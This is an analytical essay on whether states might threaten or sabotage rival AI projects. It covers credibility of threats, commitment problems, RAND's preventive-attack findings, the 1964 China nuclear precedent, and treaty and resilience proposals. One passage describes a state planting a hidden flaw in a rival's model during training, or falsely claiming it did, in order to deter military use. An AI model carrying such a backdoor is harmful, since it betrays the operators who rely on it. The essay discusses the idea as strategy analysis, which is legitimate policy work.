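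Sunk costs have a different weakness because most of what a state would buy has other uses. Chinese missiles and cyber units exist for a war over Taiwan, among other purposes, so their cost is weak evidence of how much China fears American AI. Weapons designed only to disable AI data centers would be better evidence, but they would also affect the later decision about whether to attack by making an attack cheaper or more effective. A state could also show its fear by slowing its own AI research. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack American projects would probably be willing to limit its own too. The sacrifice is smaller than it looks for a country in second place, but a government that saw AI as ordinary commercial competition would be unlikely to make it.

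### Proving a secret ability

States usually prove that a weapon works by demonstrating it, but Schelling saw that evidence that a weapon can overcome an enemy's defences may help the enemy improve them. This problem is much greater with hacking than with the ordinary weapons he had in mind, because a foothold in a laboratory's network works only until the laboratory finds it. If Chinese officials explained how they could corrupt an American training run, American engineers would fix the vulnerability, perhaps within days, and the officials would lose the ability they had revealed. But without an explanation, the Americans might not believe them.

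A state can easily prove its missile threat by parading and testing missiles in public, and its rival still cannot move a data center out of the way. But a missile strike carries a higher risk of war than the kind of attack a state cannot prove it could carry out.

A state with several separate ways into its rival's systems could reveal one to make its threat believable and still have others to use. Suppose it has four, each with a 40% chance of working when needed, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one works is 87%. Revealing one lowers this to 78%, which might be worth it for the added credibility. A state with only one way in would lose its only option. But revealing one would also prompt the rival's engineers to look for the rest, and if all four depended on the same careless supplier, the engineers might find them together.

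The state could instead demonstrate its skill on another target and let the rival infer what it can do. Stuxnet showed that a cyberattack could wreck machinery in a guarded plant, and after its discovery nobody needed technical details to take such attacks seriously. But success against Iranian centrifuges is only weak evidence of access to a particular American data center years later. The poor security of American AI companies may add more credibility, because an American official who knows of it may assume, without seeing any proof, that China has a way in. This source of credibility disappears if the companies improve their security.

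Delaney suggests an approach that avoids the problem of proof. China might plant a hidden flaw in an American model during training, or merely claim to have done so. The Americans would find it very hard to rule out such a flaw, so they might hesitate to let the model control weapons. A false claim could have much of the effect of a true one. But false claims would also be easy to make, so a government that heard such claims often would learn to ignore them.

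### Reputation and China's warnings

Political scientists disagree about whether a state's record of keeping its word affects how others judge its threats. Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, studied how German leaders assessed Britain and France in the crises of the 1930s. He found that they believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany, regardless of the two countries' history of keeping or breaking commitments. Press concludes that leaders in a crisis judge threats by present power and what is at stake.

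In a later book, quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*, Press describes leaders who ignore an enemy's past conduct but assume that the enemy is studying theirs. If this is right, a government might attack a rival's AI project mainly to protect a reputation the rival is ignoring.

*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) argues that the effect of a state's past behavior should be visible in rivals' decisions about whom to challenge, before the crises that critics such as Press have studied. A state that backs down appears to care little about the issue or to expect heavy losses from fighting. Other states revise their view of its interests and may never mention the incident again. By the time a crisis begins, leaders are concentrating on new information, such as troop movements, so records of their discussions contain little about the past.

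Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo give the example of Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had concluded from Suez in 1956 and, more recently, Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate rather than fight over a colonial possession, but Britain sent a fleet. The case shows that a reputation can influence a decision and also that it can be a poor guide. Their statistical tests found a strong relationship between a country's past conduct and its chance of facing a new dispute, with some signs that a reputation does not carry over fully from one kind of issue to another. A sceptic replied in War on the Rocks that a country's record probably has some influence, but that states do not behave as though a country must intervene in one place to be able to coerce another.

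No state has a record of attacking frontier AI projects, so any reputation for carrying out threats would have to come from other disputes. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that did not amount to much, and that Americans might wrongly take the next one for a bluff. China has also carried out a warning that Washington dismissed. In October 1950, it told the United States through the Indian ambassador in Beijing that it would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. China entered the war after they crossed.

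A simple calculation shows how much China's record could matter. Suppose American officials think China's leaders are equally likely to be determined, with a 90% chance of attacking, or reluctant, with a 10% chance, so that the overall chance of an attack is 50%. Suppose also that a reluctant government is four times as likely as a determined one to let a warning lapse. After one lapsed warning, the officials should lower the chance that the leaders are determined to 20% and the chance of an attack to 26%, far below the 71% needed in the first example. If Press is right, a determined government is just as likely as a reluctant one to let a warning lapse when the issue is minor, and the estimate should stay at 50%. On this view, a lapsed warning over an American warship or an official's visit to Taiwan reveals little about what China would do to avoid subjugation.

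Delaney and Abecassis both suggest that a state could overcome such doubts by escalating one step at a time. If a determined government is four times as likely as a reluctant one to commit a certain act of sabotage, a single act would raise the estimated chance that the government is determined from 50% to 74%, enough to deter. If the estimate started at 26%, China would need two acts. But the mildest steps are poor evidence of determination, because even a government that would never risk a war can hack a laboratory, and many governments already do. To be convincing, the sabotage would have to be open enough for American officials to know who did it, and risky enough that a reluctant government would not have dared.

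## How the threatened state could respond, and when threats lead to war

If American officials believed that China would attack an AI project, they could comply with China's demands, bargain, hide the project, speed it up, threaten sabotage in return, or wait and retaliate if attacked. Some of these responses would reassure China, but others would give it a reason to attack sooner, so a deterrent threat could help start a war.

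### Complying and bargaining

A threatened state can comply most easily when the red line is narrow, partly because its leaders can say they never meant to cross it rather than admit that they gave in. But outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has automated its research, so American restraint would do little to calm Chinese officials who could not confirm it.

Bargaining lets the threatened state ask for something in return, such as the same limits on Chinese laboratories. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that the two countries' firms could also develop some AI together or exchange technology. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks uncertainty about a rival's capabilities makes war more likely, partly because governments that disagree about who is ahead may each hold out for better terms. He expects a few spies in the rival's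 leading project to remove much of that uncertainty. Bargaining is also difficult because the project continues during the talks. If a recursion needs six months to produce a decisive advantage and the negotiations last four, Chinese officials may conclude that the Americans were only stalling.

### Hiding the project or finishing it sooner

A state that rejects the demand has reason to protect its project. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the US AI industry more resilient as an alternative to winning the race or slowing it down. Spare capacity and backup sites should not alarm China much, since they give the United States little extra power to attack anyone. Secrecy would alarm China more. Suppose Chinese officials see a 10% chance that the United States is bidding for dominance, and they think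 half of all governments making such a bid would hide their projects, compared with one in ten of the others. Discovering a hidden US project should then raise their estimate to about 36%.

A threat of sabotage changes this calculation because it gives innocent governments a reason to hide their projects too. If four in ten of them did, the same discovery would raise the estimate only to about 12%. The threat would therefore make an innocent project look less suspicious, but it would also make a real bid for dominance harder for the threatening state to recognise.

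The threatened state has a reason to speed up its AI project, because the threatening state may lose its chance to attack once the project succeeds. If China has a one in ten chance each month of stopping the project, a project that needs a year has a 28% chance of finishing, while one that needs six months has a 53% chance. Mazarr doubts that threats of attack would deter AI progress, especially if one side could reach superintelligence first. But if Chinese officials saw the project speed up, they would have less time to gather evidence and would have to decide earlier whether to attack.

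Haste is also dangerous because it could weaken safeguards. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also writes in the collection, pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. A government hurrying to finish before an attack would probably press them to relax their safeguards further. China would then have to fear both that the Americans might succeed and that they might lose control of their system.

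### Threatening sabotage in return

The United States could answer a threat to its data centers by threatening China's. This response is appealing because it is symmetrical, and American agencies already have people who can do it. But an even exchange of attacks would favour the country that is behind, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for an opponent's queen. If the leader has a 50% chance of achieving dominance and the follower 10%, and each attack removes 60% of the victim's chance, the leader loses 30 percentage points and the follower only 6.

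Mueller concludes that the leader would have to threaten more than damage to its rival's AI industry, although harsher threats are harder to believe. He mentions that a state could make escalation look more likely by placing probable targets near civilian populations. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend remote sites to make escalation less likely. Moving data centers to the desert would put fewer people in danger, but it would also make attacking the data centers look safer.

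Preparing for sabotage can cause alarm. To act quickly, American hackers would need access to Chinese networks in advance, and Chinese engineers who discovered the intrusion might think an attack had begun. Each side would also know that it could lose its access at any time, which is a reason to use it early in a crisis. Mueller notes that the threatened state could also attack its rival's means of sabotage first, which would itself be a preventive attack.

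### Retaliating after an attack

A government might retaliate because voters demanded it or to discourage a second attack. Mueller thinks the American nuclear arsenal and conventional forces do much to deter large attacks, since nobody could bomb American AI sites anonymously and crippling the whole industry would take far more than a few small attacks. But an attacker may expect no serious response if it stays below some uncertain threshold, especially if it expects to stay hidden. A firm policy of retaliation would therefore probably push China towards covert sabotage rather than rule out sabotage altogether.

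Covert sabotage lowers the risk of immediate retaliation, but it can make a later war more likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. It would overestimate its own strength, while its rival would be confident because it knew about the damage. Both would expect to win, so each would have less reason to back down.

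### The security dilemma

These responses feed on each other in what political scientists call a security dilemma. The steps one state takes to make itself safer make its rivals feel less safe, and their reactions can leave everyone worse off. Drawing on Robert Jervis's 1978 account, Sarah Kreps writes in her chapter of the collection that states unable to tell defensive preparations from offensive ones assume the worst and may attack before the other side grows stronger. She cites the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

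AI makes it particularly hard to tell defence from offence. In another chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable and both are deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Preparations for sabotage are just as ambiguous, because China could use the same access to delay a dangerous project or to cripple a harmless one.

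A threat can also speed up the race by changing what the threatened government believes about AI. Officials who had seen AI as a commercial matter would learn that their rival considered superintelligence worth a war. They might then give AI companies money, chips and military protection, and tell them to hurry. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival. A threat to bomb data centers could likewise lead the leading state to overestimate that potential.

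Kreps argues that the murky period before AGI arrives is the riskiest, and she does not think speed is the main danger. In her view, a fast race could be more stable than a slow one if governments could observe each other's progress. Brundage thinks unrestrained speed is itself the problem, because competitors cut corners. A threat of sabotage could lead the threatened state to hurry and to conceal what it is doing, a combination that worries both Kreps and Brundage.

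### Why the rising state cannot promise enough

Two governments may fail to reach a deal for reasons beyond mutual fear. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war is costly, so some bargain should leave both sides better off than fighting, and asks why rational leaders might miss it. One reason is that each side has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Another is a commitment problem, in which a good bargain exists but one side will later have reason to break it. Trager's *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) applies Fearon's argument to technology: if a new development could shift power towards one state, its rivals may attack to prevent the shift.

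Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information. Patell and Guest cite his article as the standard demonstration of this. If Powell is right, better intelligence and crisis hotlines cannot remove the danger by themselves.

In a simple example, two states divide a prize worth 1 a year, and each values a benefit next year at 0.9 of the same benefit now. Holding the whole prize for ever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, but each side loses 2 from the fighting. At even odds, war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to each state. Peace leaves them 10 to share, so both should prefer any division that gives each more than 3 to fighting.

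Now suppose that one state is rising and the other will be weaker next year. The rising state can offer the declining state the whole prize this year, but next year it will offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting then. If *p* is the declining state's chance of winning next year, peace is worth at most

1 + 0.9 × (10*p* − 2)

If the odds slip to 45%, peace is worth 3.25, which is better than the 3 from war. If they fall to 10%, a war next year would be worth −1, so the declining state would submit instead and receive nothing. Peace is then worth only this year's 1, so it fights now.

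If the rising state could commit to handing over 0.4 a year forever, the declining state would get 4 and the rising state would keep 6. Both would do better than in a war. But the rising state cannot make a binding commitment, because next year it could stop the transfers and its rival would be too weak to make it continue.

The speed of the shift matters more than its size. In the example, war becomes the better choice for the declining state if its odds of winning fall below about 42% within a year. If they fell from 50% to 10% at five points a year, peace could hold for all eight years, because the state would lose little by waiting each year. This is why an intelligence recursion worries people more than ordinary economic growth, even though both could leave one country far ahead.

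Nuclear weapons change the result by raising the cost of war. At a cost of 50, war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 50 = −45 to the declining state, while peace is worth 1 even if that state later loses everything. Any cost above 4 is enough to keep the peace when the state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 10%.

Leaders might still fight if they expected something much worse than losing the prize. Suppose a dominant rival would inflict a further loss of *L*, whether it won a war now or took over next year. War is then worth −45 − 0.5*L* and peace is worth 1 − 0.9*L*, so war is better only if *L* exceeds 115. Leaders would have to think that living under their rival would be more than twice as bad as a nuclear war. Few governments have believed that about any rival, but some descriptions of superintelligence could lead them to believe it.

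The protection is weaker against limited attacks. A state that expects sabotage to stay limited will consider mainly the cost of the sabotage, because it weights a nuclear war's cost of 50 by the small chance of such a war.

### What RAND found about preventive attacks

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether such pressures could lead to war over AGI. The two RAND researchers did not try to forecast the technology. They assumed that progress continued and examined the political consequences through three scenarios. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists:

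1. how leaders expect the balance of power to change
2. how well the available kinds of preventive action would work
3. what those actions would cost
4. how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

For AI, the first variable depends on how quickly the technology spreads through the economy and the armed forces. If it spreads slowly, a state that is behind can expect to catch up and has little reason to attack. If AI improves itself and transforms military power within months, the pressure to attack is much greater. The RAND researchers find that an attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. An attack is also more promising if AGI depends on a few vulnerable data centers, so the researchers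 recommend dispersed and hardened sites with spare capacity.

Even so, they rate the probability of war as low. Leaders would have to believe that AGI would put them at the mercy of an enemy committed to their destruction, that force could prevent it, and that the attack would not lead to an equally ruinous general war. If each of the four variables had an independent 30% chance of strongly favouring an attack, the chance of all four doing so would be less than 1%. But the variables are not independent, because a leader convinced that AI will be decisive will probably also expect a stronger rival to make extreme demands.

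Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a companion article on six ways AI could cause a major war. As RAND summarises it, leaders usually manage crises without escalating them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and human oversight and international institutions reduce the remaining risk. Mueller adds that China might not want to stop an American project, and could instead let the Americans go first, steal or copy what they learned, and try to put it to better use.

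RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about what AGI will do could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

Surprisingly, Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, and the later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats this. The earlier example suggests one reason, which is that the stronger state has more to gain from fighting while its advantage lasts. A state with a monopoly that would win a war 90% of the time, and expected its odds to fall to 50% once its rival caught up, would fight at any cost below 8. A state whose odds were about to fall from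 50% to 10%, also a drop of 40 points, would fight only at a cost below 4. A threatened state that defied the threat and completed its project might therefore become the attacker.

### How much depends on what leaders believe

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman are much more worried about war in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They dispute the argument that the United States should race to superintelligence, which assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They reply that if both assumptions hold, China would have good reason to attack before the United States finished. They also think a race would increase the risk of losing control of the AI and would undermine liberal democracy.

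Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple set of payoffs to set out the more familiar view that it is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each side then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. But if the danger of war or of losing control cuts the value of racing alone to 2.5, a side does better to hold back when it is more than 80% sure that the other will too.

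A credible threat of sabotage could reduce the value of racing alone in the same way, which is an argument in its favour. But it would not create the necessary trust, and hidden projects and the two states' intrusions into each other's networks would reduce any existing trust.

Rendall and colleagues say that sabotage might not eliminate a rival's AI programme, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless activity. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. They also worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

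These conclusions conflict less than they appear to. Katzke and Futerman ask what rational states would do if they believed in a decisive advantage, while RAND's estimate also accounts for the many other conditions an attack would require. Its low figure is therefore most reassuring while governments remain doubtful about superintelligence. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks this gives government advisers an awkward choice, because explaining how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely.

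### Why the United States did not attack China's nuclear programme

The American government faced a comparable decision in 1963 and 1964, when China was preparing its first nuclear test. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the deliberations from declassified papers in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. The prospect of a Chinese bomb deeply alarmed President Kennedy. In the spring of 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options that included sabotage, blockade, conventional bombing and a nuclear strike. That July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. In September American officials discussed commando raids with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president.

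In April 1964 Robert H. Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear facilities. He thought a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance much, because American forces would remain vastly superior and China's leaders were cautious. He also argued that the United States might not know where all the important sites were, and that even a successful raid would probably delay China's program by only a few years. An unprovoked attack, in his view, would also do great political harm to the United States and could start a wider war.

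President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed on September 15 that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. Johnson was weeks away from an election in which he was running as the candidate of restraint. His advisers left open joint action with the Soviet Union, and strikes on the nuclear sites if the United States and China began fighting over something else. Moscow again showed no interest, and China tested its bomb on October 16.

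Three of RAND's four variables weighed against an attack: the expected shift in power was modest, the raid might not have worked for long, and it could have had serious consequences. Doubts about the intelligence proved justified. American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. They had also thought the test would probably come after the end of the year, but it came sooner.

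China's response supports the worry about haste. According to Chinese accounts, leaders in Beijing knew in September 1964 that the Americans might attack, and considered postponing the test until they had built backup facilities deep in the interior. Mao Zedong decided to go ahead early, on the grounds that the bomb was for frightening people and might as well do so soon. China later built the backup sites too, so the danger of an attack led it to disperse its facilities as well as to hurry.

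China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, but it did not gain the power to dominate Asia, which some Americans had feared it would. In 1969, during border fighting with China, Soviet officials asked American diplomats how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites. The prospect of war helped bring China into border talks, but China continued its nuclear programme. President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

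This history is encouraging, but it is only partly comparable to the AI case. American leaders held back from attacking China when it had no nuclear weapons, and an attack today would be far more dangerous. But they never thought that China's first bomb would leave the United States helpless, and they might have accepted much greater risks if they had. The exception they made for a war that was already under way also seems relevant to Taiwan, since AI sites could become targets in a conflict that began for other reasons.

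### Whether agreed rules would reduce the danger

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage will be afraid whether or not anyone has written a doctrine about sabotage. Without the shared red lines and escalation ladder they propose, it would also have to guess which projects its rival would not tolerate.

The commitment problem gives this argument some support, because sabotage offers the declining state an alternative to war or submission. In the example where the state's odds were about to fall to 10%, suppose sabotage lowers its payoff by 0.5 but keeps the odds at 50%. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 0.5 = 3.2, slightly more than the 3 from war. But if sabotage works only half the time, the value of peace drops to 1.85 and war is again the better choice. Sabotage would have to work about 93%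 of the time to keep the peace, and the evidence from nuclear programmes does not support a success rate close to that.

Rules could also help a rising state bind itself. If it agreed to leave its project exposed, its rival would have some way to respond to a broken promise. But this exposure may stop mattering once the project succeeds, which is when the rival would need it most. An agreement would therefore have to keep the project from reaching that point.

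The reply is most persuasive if both governments already expect sabotage and are negotiating over how to limit it. It is much less persuasive if one government announces a red line alone, because the other has agreed to nothing and its officials may conclude that they should hide the project and finish it quickly.

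## What the threatened state must be promised in return

A government that defies a rival's threat risks an attack, but complying is risky too. The rival might attack anyway, or continue its own AI research while the complying state pauses. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons.

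### When complying looks as bad as defying

The two-step test of credibility can include this fear. In its first example, with a 50% chance of dominance worth 100 and an attack that would remove 60% of that chance and cost a further 40, the threatened state held back if it thought an attack was more than about 71% likely. If it also expects to lose *H* by holding back, the belief it needs rises to

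(*sG* + *H*) / (*sGd* + *K*)

If *H* is 30 because the rival may race ahead, the threatened state would hold back only if it believed the probability of an attack was at least 80/70, or about 114%. That is impossible, so the state goes ahead even if it is certain of an attack. The threatening state could make the threat work by promising something that reduces *H*. If *H* is 20, only complete certainty of an attack would deter the state, but if *H* is 6, believing an attack is 80% likely is enough.

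A careless attacker creates the same problem. If a state that complies still has a 25% chance of being attacked and losing 40, *H* is 10 and the required belief is 86%. At a 50% chance, the required belief is 100%. The threatening state could make a harsher threat, but that would be harder to believe and would make a mistaken attack more harmful to a state that has complied.

The fear of being overtaken is greatest when the threatening state is also ahead in AI. If Washington threatened China's AI projects, Beijing would have to stop while American companies continued. If Beijing made the threat, American officials would worry that China would use the pause to catch up and pass the United States.

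### Promising not to exploit a lead

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. They want to avert a preventive attack on the United States, and they answer the objection that it owes its adversaries no concessions by arguing that avoiding such a war is in its own interest. An American government that told China to stop while American companies continued would need to make the same promise. The promise would also have to cover those companies, because Chinese military researchers regarded AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as an extension of American state power.

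Two problems make the promise hard to believe. Patell and Guest call one the power-shift problem: penalties that restrain the United States today may mean little to it once AI has made it far stronger. The other is the type-shift problem, which is that a government's intentions may change after an election, or because dominance has come within reach. In their model, a rival refrains from war only if

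*p* ≤ *c*/*V*

where *p* is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, *c* is the rival's cost of a preventive war and *V* is its loss if it is trampled. If being trampled would be five times as bad as the war, *p* must be no more than 20%.

A government can try to show its intentions by accepting costs, and Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds. Two are tied hands (here a penalty for breaking the promise) and sunk costs. Installment costs fall due later whatever the government does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. The government incurs reducible costs at the outset but recovers them if it keeps the promise.

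Sunk costs can show that a threat is sincere, but they cannot show that this promise is. Suppose the United States would lose 100 in a preventive war, and an aggressive American government would gain 500 from dominance. A restrained government would give up as much as 100 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 600, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance of dominance. The aggressive government can therefore match any sacrifice a restrained one would make, so the rival cannot tell from the sacrifice which kind of government it faces. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

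Tied hands and reducible costs can work because they change what the government would gain by breaking its word. But the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from dominance, which is 500 in the example. Damage to the government's reputation alone would probably not be a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit, and a dominant state could ignore foreign opinion.

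The United States could put something more tangible at stake by placing many AI chips in escrow, in a country where it has little control, while continuing to use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This would reassure rivals only while the chips remained valuable compared with dominance, and AI might make the United States so rich that it could easily do without them. A government strong enough to dominate a rival might also be able to take the chips back, though it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

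### Giving up the ability to exploit it

Other states would not need to trust a state that had made itself unable to break the promise. Patell and Guest call measures that make a promise impossible to break foreclosure guarantees. For example, American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. A model that always followed such a rule would refuse to help plan a disarming strike.

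Nobody can yet make a model follow its specification that reliably, and anyone who has the model's files can easily undo the training. China would have to confirm that the known models obeyed the rule and that no secret model lacked it. A model that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that led to them, or help build a successor without the rule. So for now a sovereignty clause would be a signal rather than a guarantee. The government could strengthen that signal a little by requiring audits and a public process before anyone removed the clause from a model it used.

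Weapons could have limits as well. The engineer Eric Drexler first proposed "active shields", which could fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up a large part of the arsenal and detect attacks correctly even if either side tried to fake or hide one. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it would only have to determine its own location.

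For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining sustained diplomacy, sovereignty clauses, the appointment of officials known for restraint, and stronger congressional control over first strikes and covert action. They think none of these measures would be enough alone, but several together might be. Some could backfire. For example, if the Pentagon announced new rules for secret AI weapons, rivals might conclude that such weapons were close.

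How much reassurance the rival needs depends on what it already believes. Suppose being trampled is five times as bad as war. If China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, the promise must lower the perceived chance that the United States would abuse it to 20%. If China sees a 60% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60% chance that the United States would gain it if it is, lowering the perceived chance of abuse to about 56% is enough. China might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise would not have to last forever.

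Patell and Guest therefore consider restraint feasible under realistic uncertainty, but they think a credible promise would take major policy effort and technical breakthroughs if rivals are confident that the United States will gain the advantage and want to use it. The promise thus works best when a preventive attack is least likely anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja have the harder case of confident rivals in mind when they write that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that they overlook that states can try to build trust deliberately. This objection is fair while governments are still undecided about the danger.

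### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He doubts that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He accepts that promises alone would not be enough between governments that trust each other so little. His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds better intelligence on rival projects and enough investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Its main element is resilience, which means dispersed and defended data centers, stronger cybersecurity, and a society prepared to keep working through disruption.

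Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because both sides would be constantly ready to strike first instead of relying on their ability to retaliate. Under his strategy, a state has less to fear from leaving its rival's projects alone, because it can continue its own, and its investment in AI protects it from being left behind.

But nothing in the strategy stops a bid for dominance. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with years between a discovery and a finished product. If he is right, no single moment would let one state subdue the other. But if an intelligence recursion fits ten years of progress into one, a government that kept the commitment would have to watch its rival pull away. Mazarr concedes that a single profound threshold could change leaders' calculations. The hardened data centers would then make matters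 worse by leaving the weaker state only submission or war.

Frelinger and Mueller also model their strategy, AGI Rideout, on the stabilisation of the Cold War. It calls for a more resilient AI industry and for ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options as possible open for later.

The United States could begin this strategy alone, without trusting anyone, so it is the easier of the two to adopt. But it is not designed to restrain China's projects or to reassure China about American ones. Some of the countermeasures could alarm China, because a defence that stopped Chinese AI-enabled weapons might also weaken China's ability to retaliate. The strategy also doesn't restrict the pace of development, so developers would still have reason to hurry and might lose control of their systems.

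Resilience can also make a state more willing to hold back. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience and risk management are core parts of a competitive AI strategy. A government that expects to recover from coming second has less to lose by complying, so *H* is smaller. But the same resilience would also help it withstand sabotage, which lowers *d* and *K* and weakens the threat.

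### Sharing the benefits

A threatening state can also make compliance more attractive by offering benefits. In the first example, if the threatened state gains benefits worth 15 by holding back, the belief in the threat needed to deter it falls from 71% to 50%. Benefits can make a threat effective even when it would be too weak alone. If the attack costs only 5 beyond the damage to the project's prospects, even complete belief in the threat would not deter the state, but with benefits worth 20, a belief of about 86% is enough.

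RAND researchers include sharing the benefits of AI in a "Freedom of Action" strategy for the United States, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) goes much further. It recommends a scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. In that scenario, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

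Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to China are the ones the United States is most likely to refuse. Those terms would give China American algorithms and time to catch up, while China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Both countries may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should be ahead when the slowdown ends.

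This objection is strongest against sharing the technology itself. New medicines would shift the military balance much less than algorithms would, so the leader would risk less by sharing them. But the leader could stop sharing them once its rival had fallen too far behind to object. It could not take back published research, so an offer to publish is more believable, though it also gives up more of the leader's advantage.

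### Agreements backed by threats

If both states stop, neither has to fear that the other will use the pause to race ahead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a treaty of this kind for MIRI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Like the ban Yudkowsky proposed in *Time*, it would bind the states that enforced it. Its main rules are:

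- No training run may use more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.
- Research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would undermine verification is forbidden.

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as much computation as the limit allows, and a run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations would be 350 times the limit. People could keep using existing models, so a country that complied would still have most of what AI offers today. The research ban is there because better methods cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold each year. After four years without a ban, a permitted run could do what once took 81 times as much computation.

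Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before another country caught up. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a project. States that joined the proposed treaty would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up the American lead and that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

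In the two-step test, a treaty works by reducing *H*. If a complying state would lose 30 when its rival races ahead, and it sees a 20% chance that the rival will cheat successfully, *H* is 6 and the required belief is 80%. Inspections detect violations, and they also lower *H* by assuring each state that it isn't holding back alone. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests that rules for data centers could be verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

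The treaty would leave existing chips in use, so a country that broke it could restart quickly, giving others little time to react. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and their supply chain could extend that time to a decade or more, but they prefer to preserve safe uses of AI. Enforcement is also much easier to imagine against a small country than against the United States or China. If China broke the treaty, the United States would have better evidence and a stronger legal case than it would without a treaty, but it would still have to decide whether to risk war.

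### Shared off-switches

*AI 2040* tries to make enforcement between the two leading countries credible by making both vulnerable. The AI Futures Project, which published it, calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Either country could destroy the other's AI chips if it accepted the loss of its own. As Friedman describes it, Chinese data centers would be in Canada and American ones in Mongolia.

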